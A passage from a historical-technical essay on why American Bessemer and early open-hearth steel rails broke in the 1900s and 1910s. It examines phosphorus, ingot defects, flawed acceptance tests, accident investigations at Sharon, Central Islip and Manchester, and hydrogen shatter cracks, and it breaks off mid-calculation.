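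Colby (1908), in *Discussion Of Mr. Colby's Paper on Comparison of American and Foreign Rail-Specifications*, reported that several British and colonial railways had accepted a phosphorus limit of 0.10% when American mills could deliver sooner. He said that under similar conditions the American rails proved no more brittle than English ones with 0.07%. Colby was arguing for American exports and offered this as personal knowledge, without counts of broken rails. Based on the Japanese figures, the extra 0.03% would raise the transition temperature by about 18°C, which might matter little on a railway with mild winters but a great deal in upstate New York.

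### Hurried casting

The mill poured molten steel into tall iron moulds to make ingots, which it reheated and rolled into rails. Steel shrinks as it solidifies, and the outside of an ingot solidifies first. The liquid in the middle sinks to fill the space, leaving a hollow called a pipe near the top.

The top of the ingot also has the worst composition. 911Metallurgist's *Train Tire Wheel Manufacturing from Ingot* explains that carbon, phosphorus and sulphur tend to collect in the metal that solidifies last, an effect called segregation. This metal lies in the same part of the ingot as the pipe. A batch that averaged 0.10% phosphorus could therefore produce some rails with much more than that in the middle.

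Robert Hunt, a Chicago engineer who sat on the civil engineers' rail committee, explained in a patent why rolling does not repair a pipe. Hunt (1905) wrote in *Process of Perfecting Cast-Steel Ingots* that mills poured the steel "with the least possible delay", and that impurities on the walls of the pipe stopped the walls from welding together under the rolls. Mills had to scrap such rails, but some escaped detection and caused wrecks. Makers knew several ways to produce sound ingots, such as pouring slowly or compressing the steel as it set, but generally ignored them because they required too much time, labour or material. Hunt was promoting a cheaper remedy, a thin steel rod dropped into the middle of the ingot, so he had a reason to stress how bad the usual practice was.

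Rolling stretches a small hollow in the ingot into a long flaw in the rail. The smallest ingots that Davis lists measured 18 by 19 inches, or 342 square inches in cross-section, and a rail of 100 pounds per yard has a cross-section of about 9.8 square inches. Rolling therefore made the metal about 35 times longer, so six inches of pipe would become a seam more than 17 feet long.

The obvious protection was to cut off the top of the ingot, called the discard, and remelt it. Sound steel ordinarily required a discard of about one-third, according to 911Metallurgist's *Sound Steel Ingots*. The correspondent reported that mills had once cut off a third but now removed a tenth or less, so an ingot that used to make two 80-pound rails made three. Much of the steel in the third rail was metal that the mill would previously have remelted.

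Mills had also saved time in mixing and rolling. They used to give the spiegel, which supplied carbon and manganese, time to spread through the molten steel. Now they added it just before pouring, which could leave some of the steel harder than the rest. They also rolled rails in fewer passes. Davis noted that a 60-pound rail had once taken thirty, while a 100-pound rail now took fifteen to eighteen. More passes work the metal more thoroughly, and finishing at a lower temperature gives a finer and tougher grain. In *Notes on Rail-Steel*, Hunt (1905) considered this mechanical treatment much more important than chemical composition.

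The engineers' committee had some evidence for this view. Failure reports for the winter of 1908–09 showed that differences in composition and mill treatment could outweigh any advantage from the shape of the rail. Some rails with a new, heavier base were as bad as rails of the old design. Tests at the Watertown Arsenal, an army works in Massachusetts, had shown that an unsound ingot could not make a sound rail. Even so, the committee declined to fix how much metal each mill should discard, because the right amount depended on how carefully the mill worked. Its specification instead required the mill to keep cutting until the whole face showed sound metal.

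Ingot defects can explain late failures as well as early ones, because a crack may take years to spread from a small flaw.

### Broken rails in New York

The best-known figures came from New York State's railroad commission. The state's principal steam railways removed 3,014 broken rails from their tracks in the first three months of 1907, up from 826 in the same months of 1906, according to The New York Times' *Amazing Increase in Broken Rails* (1907). The commission recorded 2,849 in all of 1906. The newspaper gave 1,831 for early 1905, while another press report, *Many Broken Rails Removed*, gave 1,331.

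By either figure, breaks fell by more than a third between early 1905 and early 1906, then more than tripled within a year. The quality of the rails could not have changed that quickly, since most of them stayed in place from one winter to the next. Rails break much more often in severe cold, so the weather probably accounts for part of the swing.

The ages of the rails are more informative than the totals. Of the rails that broke in early 1907, 836 were laid in 1906 and only 29 dated from 1901, before the trust changed the composition. The New York Times also reported that the breaks were concentrated in recently rolled rails. If several years of ageing had been the main cause, the 1901 rails should have been more likely to break than the 1906 rails, which had been in the track for fifteen months at most.

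These are counts, and a failure rate also requires the number of rails from each year still in use. For the two groups to have failed at the same rate, railways would have needed 29 times as many rails from 1906 as from 1901, which is unlikely. By the correspondent's figures, American railways built 15,000 miles of new line in 1906, up from 5,000 to 8,000 a year before. That is at most a threefold increase, so the newer rails would still have failed almost ten times as often. This is only a rough check, because the mileage covers the whole country and omits rails that replaced old ones.

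Newer rails may also have carried more traffic. Railways tended to put new, heavy rails on main lines, and the commission's tables showed that some very old rails were still in use, especially on branch lines. Rails of 100 pounds per yard accounted for 1,295 of the breaks in early 1907, and about three-quarters of those were on the main line of the Lake Shore railway and the eastern main line of the New York Central. If railways had moved the rails of 1901 to quiet branch lines by then, those rails would have broken less often even if they were more brittle. A fair comparison would use breaks per million tons carried.

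Another possibility is that the worst rails of 1901 had already broken in earlier winters, leaving only sound ones by 1907. The newer rails might then have been no worse than the older ones had been at the same age. Checking this would require the number of 1901 rails that broke in their first winter or two. But if the breakage rate fell as weak rails dropped out, that would count against the ageing account as much as a decline in quality at the mills would.

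The New York figures therefore make slow ageing an unlikely main cause of the breaks in 1907. They are much weaker evidence against fast ageing. By the estimate in the previous section, strain ageing at 20°C takes days or weeks, so a rail laid in the summer of 1906 could have finished ageing before its first winter. The figures also do not rule out brittleness that nitrogen caused while the rail was cooling at the mill.

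### The steelmakers' reply

The steelmakers at first denied there was a problem. In 1907 Alva Dinkey, president of Carnegie Steel, the trust's main rail producer, told The New York Times that the mills' rails were the best ever made. He added that broken or defective rails had never caused so small a percentage of wrecks. This could be true even though more rails were breaking, because track workers found many broken rails before a train derailed. Steel men in Pittsburgh suspected the railways of attacking Bessemer rails to force the mills to make open-hearth rails, which the trust was not yet ready to do.

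According to the correspondent, the trust's officials later stopped denying that high-phosphorus Bessemer rails failed and offered three explanations: low-phosphorus ore had run out, demand for rails had risen so suddenly that the mills could not keep up even by working day and night, and the railways were running trains too heavy for their rails. The officials also argued that switching to open-hearth furnaces would cost as much as building the plants had and would stop production during the change.

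The shortage of ore and the rush of orders explain why the mills made worse rails, so citing them means conceding the railways' main complaint. The editor of Scientific American, whom the correspondent regarded as impartial, largely accepted both explanations, concluding that excess phosphorus caused most of the breaks and that haste had made matters worse.

Heavier trains are an alternative explanation because they could have broken the rails even if the steel had not changed. Charles Dudley, the president of the American Society for Testing Materials, gave figures for the previous 25 years in an address summarised in *«Rail» Question in North America* (1909). Rails had doubled in weight, but axle loads had risen by 75% for cars and 100% for locomotives, traffic on important lines had more than tripled, and trains ran faster. Dudley also said that American Bessemer steel had become worse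 over the same period. As York (1909) noted in *A Reliable Steel Rail and How to Make It*, Dudley argued that rails had to be considerably better than before to meet the railways' needs.

The doubling of the rail's weight offset more of the extra load than it might seem. Engineers can treat a rail as a beam on a springy foundation. The bending moment under a wheel is then proportional to P × I^(1/4), where P is the wheel load and I measures the stiffness of the rail's cross-section. Dividing the moment by the section modulus Z gives the stress. For rails of the same shape, if w is the weight per yard, I grows as w² and Z as w^(3/2), so

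stress ∝ P × w^(1/2) ÷ w^(3/2) = P/w

Doubling both the wheel load and the weight of the rail leaves the bending stress unchanged. A heavier rail gives less protection against the pressure where the wheel touches it, which rises by about a quarter when the load doubles on wheels of the same size. Three times as much traffic also makes cracks grow sooner, and a wheel with a flat spot hits the rail harder at higher speeds.

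The timing fits the steelmakers' argument less well. Trains had been getting heavier for decades. In *Important Results Obtained in the Past Fifteen Years* (1900), P. H. Dudley, who designed rails for the New York Central, already described passenger locomotives of 100 to 110 tons running at 50 to 60 miles an hour. Such gradual growth can't explain why breaks more than tripled between two winters. It also can't explain the difference between the rails of 1901 and 1906 unless the newer ones carried much more of the heavy traffic, which is possible on the main lines.

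The railways' own investigation had a weakness too. A commission appointed by the American Railway Association collected rails that had broken and derailed trains, and its chemists and metallurgists found them to be of poor quality. But to show that poor quality caused the breaks, the commission would also have needed to examine rails that had survived similar traffic. If those were just as bad, the traffic or the track would explain why some rails broke and others didn't.

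The two sides had not settled the matter by 1910. The engineers' committee knew of no railway that had bought rails in the previous two years under a specification it found entirely satisfactory. The specifications in use were compromises that generally satisfied neither side.

### How much room is left for nitrogen

Under the engineers' account, nitrogen could still have been a lesser cause of the crisis. The 1910 specification set limits for carbon, manganese, silicon, phosphorus and sulphur but did not mention nitrogen, so the mills' routine analyses would not have revealed its effect. *Metallurgy of Steel* reports that acid Bessemer steel was harder than basic open-hearth steel of the same listed composition. An unlisted element could explain the difference, and nitrogen is an obvious candidate, though oxygen is another.

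Nitrogen does not easily explain why breakages rose. The mills blew air through molten iron in 1901 just as they did in 1906, and there is no evidence that the later steel took up more nitrogen. But the limit on phosphorus, the size of the discard and the speed of the work did change.

But nitrogen could have made the extra phosphorus more harmful. Each element did more damage when the other was present, so the same rise in phosphorus would have embrittled a Bessemer rail more than an open-hearth one. Investigators who measured only phosphorus would have blamed it for the whole effect.

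## Why acceptance tests passed rails that later broke

Railways accepted rails only after samples of the steel had passed a chemical analysis and a drop test at the mill. Two federal accident investigations show what these tests could miss. At Sharon, North Dakota, in 1911, the rail broke at a flaw that had been there since it left the mill. At Central Islip, New York, in 1918, the cracks seem to have formed after many years in the track.

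### What the mill tested

In March 1910, American railway engineers adopted a new rail specification, which the American Society of Civil Engineers reprinted. It required the mill to finish all testing before shipping the rails.

For the chemical test, the crew cast a small ingot from the steel in the ladle, and a chemist drilled into it and analysed the chips. A Bessemer mill reported the carbon in every heat, but reported phosphorus and the other elements only as an average for each day or night shift. This average could hide a bad heat, since nine heats with 0.09% phosphorus and one with 0.15% would average 0.096%, which is within the limit of 0.10%.

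For the drop test, the mill cut a piece four to six feet long from the rail that came from the top of an ingot, where the worst steel collects. The piece had to be between 40°F and 100°F (4°C and 38°C). Workers laid it head up on supports three feet apart and dropped a 2,000-pound weight on it. The weight fell 16 feet for a 70-pound rail, 18 feet for rails of 80 to 90 pounds and 20 feet for a 100-pound rail. After an 18-foot fall, it hit the piece at about 23 miles an hour. If the piece didn't break, workers notched it and broke it to look for flaws inside.

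The mill tested two pieces from each heat, and a third if either of them broke. The railway accepted the heat if two pieces survived, and rejected every rail from it if two broke without showing a flaw. These rules let through many heats of uneven quality. If each piece from a heat independently had a one in five chance of breaking without showing a flaw, the heat would have a 0.8² + 2 × 0.2 × 0.8², or about 90%, chance of passing.

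The engineers had not yet agreed how far a test piece should bend, so one that hardly bent could pass as long as it did not break. The 1915 rules that Davis reprinted fixed this by requiring the steel to stretch by at least 6% over one inch, or by 5% over each of two neighbouring inches. But they now required only one test piece per Bessemer heat, and a 15-ton heat made about thirty 85-pound rails.

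Earlier rules were even looser. In the address summarised in *«Rail» Question in North America*, Charles Dudley complained that the maker used to choose the test rail and that one rail represented five heats. If it passed, the buyer accepted everything from all five. Under the newer rules, the buyer's inspector chose the test rail.

All these drop tests bent the rail along its length, so they stretched the steel only lengthwise. The stretching was in the base if the piece lay head up, or in the head if it lay base up, the position the 1915 rules preferred. Rolling had drawn gas holes and slag out into seams that also ran lengthwise. Davis compared the finished rail to a stick of wood, which is stronger along the grain than across it. A lengthwise pull does little to open the seams, but a pull across the rail can split it.

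### Sharon, North Dakota, 1911

At about 9:23 on the morning of 30 December 1911, a rail broke near Sharon, North Dakota, as the Oregonian, a Great Northern passenger train from St Paul to Spokane, was climbing a slight grade at about 25 miles an hour. The temperature was −18°F (−28°C), with a strong wind and light snow. The rail broke at the start of a gentle curve. The engine stayed on the track, but four cars fell to the foot of a 20-foot embankment. Cooking ranges set fire to two of them, and the fire destroyed three. Five people died and 18 were injured, according to the Interstate Commerce Commission's *Report of Accident on the Great Northern Railway Near Sharon, N. Dak* (1912).

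The Illinois Steel Company had made the 85-pound rail by the Bessemer process in August 1906. The railway laid it on 30 August, so it had been in the track for five years and four months. James Howard, a physicist at the Bureau of Standards, examined the whole rail, including 18 fragments from the broken section.

Howard found that the head had split lengthwise for almost eight feet. The split must have grown under many trains, and it left a dark streak on the running surface that the Commission thought track inspectors should have noticed. But he concluded that the final break began in the base, at a seam more than six inches long and about a tenth of an inch deep. A crescent-shaped piece broke away along this seam, and the fracture then ran up through the web and head. The wheels knocked off fragments until the gap was 5 feet 5 inches long.

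To see why lengthwise tests had not revealed the seams, Howard planed a piece of the base down to a quarter of an inch thick and bent it crosswise. It split along the seams into three strips, with practically no stretching. He then bent the middle strip lengthwise, and it folded through 180 degrees without breaking. His other tests showed a similar contrast:

| Test of the Sharon rail | Direction of the pull | How far the steel stretched |
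|---|---|---|
| Small specimen pulled apart | Lengthwise | About 17% |
| Small specimen pulled apart | Crosswise | 2% |
| Full rail section, bent slowly | Lengthwise | 15–16%, without breaking |
| Full rail section, three drop tests | Lengthwise | 3–7% |

The drop tests used a 2,000-pound weight falling 17 feet. Howard saw no flaw in any of the broken faces, but when he bent the bases of two of the broken ends crosswise, they too split along seams. The same metal could therefore look sound in the official test and fail at once when he bent it crosswise.

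The Interstate Commerce Commission correctly concluded that the tests then in use could not reliably find such seams. But the rail did not do well in the drop test either. The first piece broke at the first blow. Howard judged its stretch and soundness satisfactory, but under the 1910 rules a broken piece counted against its heat. The other two pieces stretched only 3% to 5%, which would probably have been too little under the 1915 rules.

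The steel therefore stretched much less under a blow than under a slow load. Steel near its transition temperature behaves this way because a sudden load gives it less time to yield. This rail may already have been this brittle in 1906, and the mill may have accepted it because a piece from another rail survived the drop test. Or it may have lost toughness in the track. Howard's figures cannot show which happened, because the Commission gave no drop-test result for this rail when it was new.

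The chemical test had been just as uninformative. The mill had reported 0.53% carbon for the rails it delivered. Howard found between 0.37% and 0.77% at different points in this one rail, with the least near the running surface and the most deep in the head. Phosphorus and sulphur had also collected near the high-carbon steel. A small test ingot solidifies too quickly for its elements to separate this much, so its analysis could match the liquid steel but not most of the rail. Howard suspected that the split head had started at seams between the hard steel in the centre and the softer steel around it.

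About 600 rails failed on the Great Northern's Minot division in 1910 and 1911. In 80% of them the fracture started from a seam in the base, and only 7% showed no sign of a defect. Of 936 defective rails that the railway recorded between November 1911 and January 1912, 605 were 90-pound rails made in 1908 or later, so they were at most about four years old. These counts don't give failure rates, but they show that large numbers of rails failed within a few years of being made.

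### Central Islip, New York, 1918

The derailment of a troop train on the Long Island Railroad in 1918 is a better test of the idea that rails became brittle with age. At about four in the morning on 15 April, the train's 12 steel coaches were carrying soldiers from Camp Upton to their port of embarkation at about 30 miles an hour when two neighbouring rails broke east of Central Islip. Four coaches ended up on their sides and others left the track. Three men died and 30 were injured, according to the U.S. Army's *WW I move of 77th Division of New York draftees*. The Interstate Commerce Commission's *Report of the Chief of the Bureau of Safety Covering the Investigation* (1918) puts the number of injured at 36.

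The Lackawanna Iron and Steel Company had rolled the 80-pound Bessemer rails at Scranton, Pennsylvania, in 1898. According to the Commission, they had been in service for 20 years. They looked good and had worn little, but Howard, who by now worked for the Commission, found 14 transverse fissures in the two rails. Some had a silvery surface, which meant that air had not reached them and they had still been entirely inside the head.

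The steel was among the worst Howard had seen. Some parts were spongy, others were hard to machine, and one flange had holes along its length. Small specimens from the head of one rail stretched between 1.5% and 10.5% before they broke. Yet the railway knew of no transverse fissures in these rails under its earlier, lighter traffic. The war then raised the tonnage seven to ten times and brought heavier trains. Howard inferred that the new traffic had caused the fissures and that the poor steel had contributed little, if anything.

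This inference depends mainly on timing, and Howard acknowledged that he did not know when the fissures had begun or how fast they had grown. The extra tonnage alone may not explain them, because the United States had been at war for only a year. If the rails had carried the old traffic for 19 years and seven to ten times as much in the twentieth, that last year accounted for roughly a quarter to a third of their total tonnage. The greater weight of each train may therefore have mattered more than the number of trains.

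Steel can last much longer under a lighter load. Howard cited experiments in which a machine spun loaded steel bars, so that each turn stretched and compressed the surface. At a stress of 60,000 pounds per square inch, a bar broke after about 12,500 turns. At half that stress, another bar survived more than 76 million. The experimenters then raised the stress on the second bar to 60,000 pounds, and it broke after 8,100 turns. The lighter load may have damaged it, but such bars vary too much in how long they last for one comparison to establish this.

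#### Twenty-year-old rails that still bent

Howard's team also tested other rails that Lackawanna had rolled in February and March 1898. Four were full-length rails that had lain just beyond the two broken ones, and the derailing train had bent them sideways without breaking them. The team bent them further under a steam hammer, with the head on the stretched side, and one moved five feet out of line without breaking. Five shorter pieces came from rails elsewhere on the railroad that had each already shown a fissure. These pieces were brittle, and breaking two of them exposed eight more fissures.

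The five-foot bend is less impressive than it sounds, because a long rail moves much farther out of line than a short one bent to the same curve. A 30-foot rail bent evenly into a bow five feet deep has a radius of about 22 feet. A six-foot piece bent to that radius would be only two and a half inches out of line. But this curve would still stretch the surface of a five-inch-high rail by about 1%, roughly four times the stretch at which the steel would yield, and a truly brittle rail would have snapped well before that.

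This rail was not brittle, although it came from the same mill as the two that broke, was about the same age and had carried the same trains. The test is therefore strong evidence against the idea that age alone made all such Bessemer rails brittle after twenty years. The short pieces were brittle, but hidden fissures could explain that even if the surrounding steel had not changed.

Ageing may still have contributed to the brittleness. Nobody measured the nitrogen in these rails, and the one that bent may have contained little. It may also have started out very tough and lost some of that toughness over the years. The Commission did not report the temperature during the bending tests, and a rail that bends on a mild day can still break in a hard frost. But the test makes it unlikely that age alone explains why two rails shattered while their neighbours only bent.

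### Four kinds of miss, and the use of a longer test

A test can miss a future failure because it uses the wrong sample, loads the sample in the wrong direction, creates the wrong conditions or is too short. Running the test for longer reliably helps only with the last problem, and the other three had quicker fixes.

The error about carbon at Sharon came from using the wrong sample, and a longer analysis of the test ingot would still have found 0.53%. Davis describes an analysis of finished open-hearth rails that the Pennsylvania Railroad began to require in 1915. A chemist measured carbon at one point in the upper part of the head and another where the head met the web, and the second result had to be within 12% of the first. At Sharon, the carbon low in the head was 38% higher than the carbon near the running surface (0.73% against 0.53%), so a rail like that would probably have failed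 this test.

Testing one piece also reveals little about the other ingots in a heat, because one ingot can be sound and the next full of holes. Some buyers therefore asked for a piece from the top of every ingot, and workers notched and broke each piece to look for flaws. This increased the number of samples but still didn't test how the rails would hold up over time in the track.

The seams at Sharon went unnoticed because the mill tested the steel lengthwise. Howard's crosswise bend would have exposed them on the day the rail was made. Davis described an even quicker check, in which one or two hammer blows break a crescent out of a seamy base but bend a sound one. Repeating the lengthwise bend would have added little. A long trial in real track would eventually have revealed the fault, because wheels also strain a rail crosswise, but it could have taken years and caused a derailment.

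Mills tested rails at warmer temperatures than those of a northern winter. The 1910 rules allowed test pieces as cold as 40°F, which was still 58°F (32°C) warmer than the air at Sharon, and by 1915 the minimum had risen to 60°F. The 32°C difference is close to the 36°C and 40°C shifts in transition temperature that the Japanese experiments suggest for the extra phosphorus and nitrogen in Bessemer steel. A rail could therefore bend in the mill and break in a North Dakota winter without having aged at all. The mill could have checked for this by chilling the piece before dropping the weight. Howard did not report any tests at −18°F, so how much the cold contributed to the failure at Sharon remains unknown.

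Central Islip is the clearest case of a test that was too short, because a single blow on a new rail could not reproduce the effect of years of passing wheels. But even a trial lasting nearly twenty years might not have found a fissure if it had used the traffic of 1898. The mill would also have had to predict the trains of 1918 and test the rail under their loads.

The number and weight of the loads mattered more than how much time had passed. Howard reported that experimenters had produced transverse fissures in rails by pressing them repeatedly from end to end. This took 52,000 to 254,000 blows for each 33 feet of rail. In one case they delivered about 85,000 blows to half a rail, which would take roughly a day at one blow a second.

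Rolling wheels also changed the rail itself, in a way that did not depend on nitrogen. Howard had two lengths of new rail laid in the Baltimore & Ohio's track in August 1916 and removed after ten months and 23.7 million tons of traffic. Metal at the top of the head, which had been almost free of internal stress, was now under compression of between 9,000 and 21,600 pounds per square inch. He argued that tests on new rails could not establish a safe working load, because this stress was not yet present. He blamed the stress and the bending under each wheel for the fissures, though metallurgists later traced many of them to hydrogen left in the steel.

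Acceptance tests would also have come too soon to detect strain ageing by nitrogen, but on the earlier estimate this takes no more than about a month at 20°C. A mill could have bent a piece slightly, left it in a warm room for a month and then done the usual drop test, but the 1910 and 1915 specifications did not require any such delay.

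## What the change to open-hearth steel fixed

In 1907 American mills made about 93% of their new rails from Bessemer steel, but by 1915 they made about 80% from open-hearth steel. The new rails failed less often, but they also developed transverse fissures, which could take months or years of traffic to break a rail. According to the common account, the change ended the trouble because open-hearth steel contained less nitrogen, but the new rails also had less phosphorus and more carbon, and many came from newer mills.

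### Ten years of rail production

The American steelmakers' trade association published each year's rail output by process, in long tons of 2,240 pounds. In thousands of tons, the figures were:

| Year | Bessemer | Open-hearth | All rails | Open-hearth share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | 3,791 | 186 | 3,978 | 5% |
| 1907 | 3,380 | 253 | 3,634 | 7% |
| 1908 | 1,349 | 572 | 1,921 | 30% |
| 1909 | 1,767 | 1,257 | 3,024 | 42% |
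| 1910 | 1,884 | 1,751 | 3,636 | 48% |
| 1911 | 1,053 | 1,677 | 2,823 | 59% |
| 1912 | 1,100 | 2,105 | 3,328 | 63% |
| 1913 | 818 | 2,528 | 3,503 | 72% |
| 1914 | 324 | 1,526 | 1,945 | 78% |
| 1915 | 327 | 1,775 | 2,204 | 81% |

The totals include rails rerolled from old ones and a small amount of iron and electric-furnace steel. Kindl's *The Rolling Mill Industry* (1913) gives the same totals for 1910 and 1911.

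The sharpest change came in 1908, after a financial panic had cut orders for rails almost in half. Output of Bessemer rails fell by 60% that year, while output of open-hearth rails more than doubled. Bessemer rail tonnage never returned to its earlier level, even when total demand for rails recovered.

Railway track changed to open-hearth steel much more slowly than the mills did. Of the Bessemer and open-hearth rails that American mills made from 1906 to 1911, only about 30% by weight were open-hearth, and nearly all the older steel rails still in use were Bessemer. A fall in breakages across the whole network would therefore have come years after the change in production. By 1953 the change in the track was long complete on at least one line. Western Pacific's *About Rails* (1953) describes the railway's rails as open-hearth steel.

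### Why the mills changed

According to Davis, mills changed to open-hearth steel because ores low in phosphorus were running out and a basic open-hearth furnace let them make tougher rails from poorer ore. A few mills with large reserves of low-phosphorus ore kept the Bessemer process, which some makers considered cheaper.

The ore shortage alone would not have forced the change, because the steel trust had already responded to it by raising the phosphorus limit and selling the rails anyway. That stopped working when the railways objected, which made high-phosphorus steel harder to sell. The slump of 1908 probably strengthened the railways' position, since the mills were short of orders.

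But the trust had begun to invest in open-hearth steel before the worst of the dispute. In 1906 it started building a huge open-hearth works at Gary, Indiana, which made its first steel in early 1909. In late 1907 it also bought the Tennessee Coal, Iron and Railroad Company, which was already making open-hearth rails in Alabama and was enlarging its mill to a capacity of 600,000 tons a year. The outcry over the broken rails of early 1907 cannot have caused the decision to build Gary, though it may have helped bring orders to the new works.

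Steelmakers also built open-hearth furnaces because the furnaces could use scrap, a reason that had little to do with rails. NBER, an American economic research institute, found that steel output grew faster than blast-furnace output in the early twentieth century, and that the shift from Bessemer to open-hearth was an important reason. Steelmakers would probably have built more open-hearth furnaces even if Bessemer rails had never broken.

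Davis did not give nitrogen as a reason, and Braune's 1906 warning had won little support, so if the change did fix a nitrogen problem, it did so by accident.

### Why the failure rates cannot isolate nitrogen

The American Railway Engineering Association collected reports of failed rails from its members. Summarising the comparison, Davis wrote that the failure rate of Bessemer rails was "much higher" than that of open-hearth rails of the same section under similar conditions. He added that the two steels were almost equally strong under a steady pull, but Bessemer steel was weaker under a sudden load, especially in cold weather.

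This is good evidence that the change helped. The rails compared had the same section, so the open-hearth rails did not do better merely because they were heavier or had thicker bases. The weakness under sudden loads in the cold also fits a higher transition temperature, but nitrogen and phosphorus would both raise that temperature, by similar amounts according to the Japanese figures.

Open-hearth rails contained more carbon than Bessemer rails, which should have made them more brittle, yet they failed less often. The failure rates may therefore understate the combined benefit of less phosphorus and less nitrogen. Separating the effects of the two elements would require rails in which only one of them changed.

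Mills had also changed how they worked, and some had rebuilt their plants. Davis believed that quality had improved in the years before 1915 because of better rail sections, better mill practice, more uniform steel and thorough inspection. TIME's *Science* (1939) reported that Bessemer steel was still less uniform because workers judged each batch by eye. But Davis thought open-hearth rails were more prone to pipe and segregation because their ingots were larger, and he warned that a carefully made Bessemer rail could outlast a carelessly made open-hearth one.

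Conditions described as "similar" can also differ greatly. Davis described one railway district in which a stretch on sandy, well-drained ground had only two-fifths as many rail failures as a stretch on wet clay. If a railway laid its new open-hearth rails where it had also improved the drainage, the drainage alone could have more than halved their failures. In 1915 few open-hearth rails had been in the track for more than about seven years, so the comparison also gave little evidence of how they would behave after twenty.

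A fair test of nitrogen would have needed rails from each of these groups:

| Steel | Nitrogen | Phosphorus |
|---|---|---|
| Acid Bessemer, high-phosphorus ore | High | High |
| Acid Bessemer, low-phosphorus ore | High | Low |
| Acid open-hearth, high-phosphorus ore | Low | High |
| Basic open-hearth | Low | Low |

Comparing the second and fourth groups would show the effect of nitrogen at low phosphorus, if carbon, casting, age and traffic were also alike. The American change mostly replaced the first group with the fourth. Rails made by the duplex process might also have helped. Mills began this steel in a Bessemer converter and finished it in an open-hearth furnace, which could remove the phosphorus. But bubbles of carbon monoxide would have carried off some of the nitrogen there, so an investigator would have had to measure what remained.

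### Manchester, New York, 1911

On 25 August 1911, an eastbound Lehigh Valley Railroad train with two engines and fourteen cars slowed to pass through the freight yard at Manchester, New York. The drivers had just begun to speed up when a rail broke beneath the train, just before a bridge. The engines and first five cars stayed on the track. The sixth car partly derailed, and every car behind it left the rails. Two wooden coaches fell about 40 feet into the stream bed below. The accident killed 29 people and injured 62, according to the Interstate Commerce Commission (1911).

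This rail was made of open-hearth steel and was almost new. The Bethlehem Steel Company rolled it in December 1909, and the railway first laid it on 31 October 1910, less than ten months before it broke. The signals worked by an electric current that ran through the track, so a break would have set them to danger. They showed clear as the train approached, which suggests that the rail was still in one piece.

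James Howard, who later investigated Sharon and Central Islip, examined the fragments. He found transverse fissures in the head and a pipe containing slag along almost the whole rail. The Commission named the fissures and lengthwise seams in the head as the primary cause and the pipe as a secondary one. The rail came from the top of its ingot, where the pipe forms, although the mill had discarded 20% of the ingot. Pipes were an older fault that the change to open-hearth steel had not removed.

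The railway had missed a chance to find the pipe. In December 1910 it had warned its track workers to look for piped rails. The following April, workers shortened this rail from 30 to 24 feet to fit a new track layout and drilled fresh bolt holes near the cut end. After the accident, investigators could see the pipe in the holes and on the cut face, and the Commission concluded that the workers should have seen it too. The fissures were hidden inside the head, so the workers would not have seen them.

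Howard believed the fissures formed while the rails were in use, when heavy wheels strained the hard steel beyond what it could bear. The Commission therefore asked for research into whether high-carbon steel carried dangers not covered by the specifications. Open-hearth steel's low phosphorus had made the extra carbon acceptable, so one of its main benefits was now under suspicion.

The Commission counted 249 derailments from broken rails in 1911, up from fewer than 80 in 1902. Open-hearth rails can't explain most of this increase, since they were still a small minority of the rails in use. But the increase does show that the change to open-hearth steel had not yet made American track safe.

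#### Fissures in the two kinds of steel

The Central Islip wreck proved that Bessemer rails could develop fissures too. But railways had recorded fewer fissures in Bessemer rails than in open-hearth rails, and Davis reported few in any rail made before 1909. Howard could not attribute the lower count in Bessemer rails to better steel, because the ones from Central Islip were so poor. He suggested that a loose internal structure might let the metal adjust to strain without cracking, but he had no direct evidence.

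The rails in his 1918 report for the Interstate Commerce Commission varied widely in age. Besides the two rails at Central Islip, he described Bessemer rails that had shown fissures after 3 years and 9 months, 8 years, 13 years and 16 years. Six other rails, at least two of them open-hearth, had lasted between 5 months and 6½ years. Another rail, with 0.78% carbon, developed a fissure in under two years even though its steel looked unusually uniform.

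These ages exaggerate the contrast. American mills had made few open-hearth rails before 1908, so hardly any could have been 16 years old by 1918. Howard also chose his examples to illustrate different kinds of steel, and he left out the many rails that never developed fissures. Still, the early failures are hard to reconcile with the idea that low-nitrogen steel was safe from delayed breakage.

### Hydrogen and slow cooling

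According to Davis, the steelmakers and the railways agreed by 1915 that each fissure began at a small break inside the steel and grew as passing wheels repeatedly bent the rail. The steelmakers blamed heavy loads for the first break, while the railways blamed the mills.

Both sides had some evidence. In a laboratory, J. S. Unger of Carnegie Steel produced fissures in new rails that had never been in a track. On the railways' side, Robert Job of the Lehigh Valley took out rails that lay next to fissured rails, broke them in drop tests and found no fissures. The neighboring rails had carried the same trains as the failed ones, so he argued that the failed rails must have left the mill with a defect.

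In August 1916 the New York Central Railroad announced that it had found the cause of the fissures in its rails and the remedy. Chase reports in *The Wonder Book Of Knowledge* that the railway had its rails rolled from reheated blooms, the thick bars that a mill makes from an ingot before shaping the rail. None of these rails had yet developed a fissure. The railway's experts partly blamed rapid cooling, caused by the rolls or by gusts of air on the cooling beds. This was close to the eventual answer, but they thought rapid cooling disturbed the steel's crystal structure. The railway also announced its success too soon, since a fissure could take years to appear.

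The first breaks became easier to study after testers at the Pennsylvania Railroad etched slices of rail with strong acid in 1919. The acid widened fine, almost invisible cracks inside the head, which engineers called shatter cracks. In 1931 the railways and steelmakers began funding a joint investigation at the University of Illinois under the engineer Herbert Moore, whose team traced transverse fissures to these cracks. By the late 1930s, experimenters there and in Germany had identified hydrogen as the main cause. Steel that had absorbed hydrogen cracked when it cooled quickly, while similar steel with little hydrogen did not.

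The hydrogen in the molten steel came mainly from water in damp lime, rusty scrap and the furnace gases. Steel holds much less hydrogen when solid and cold than when molten, so as the rail cooled, the surplus had to leave the metal or collect inside it. Hydrogen atoms that met at a tiny cavity joined into molecules too large to move back into the crystal, and pressure built up. Together with the stresses from uneven cooling, this pressure could split the steel. Solano-Alvarez and Bhadeshia still list such cracking, which they call flaking, among the faults that hydrogen can cause in a rolled rail.

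This explains several observations that had puzzled investigators. The head is the thickest part of a rail, so hydrogen in its centre had the farthest to travel, and fissures were much more common there than in the base. The amount of hydrogen varied from heat to heat, so only one of two neighbouring rails carrying the same trains might crack. Traffic also mattered, because a shatter crack could remain harmless until passing wheels enlarged it.

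Hydrogen may also explain why fissures were less common in Bessemer steel. Gas bubbling through the converter could have carried hydrogen away, just as carbon monoxide carried away some of the nitrogen. In an open-hearth furnace, the metal lay for hours under a flame that contained steam, a possible source of hydrogen. But the two kinds of rail also differed in carbon content, size and traffic, so hydrogen may not explain the whole difference.

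#### Letting the hydrogen out

Hydrogen atoms are so small that they move through hot steel very quickly. At 400°C, a typical diffusion coefficient for hydrogen in iron is about 2 × 10⁻⁸ m² per second. The middle of a rail head is about 2 cm from the surface, so the time needed is roughly

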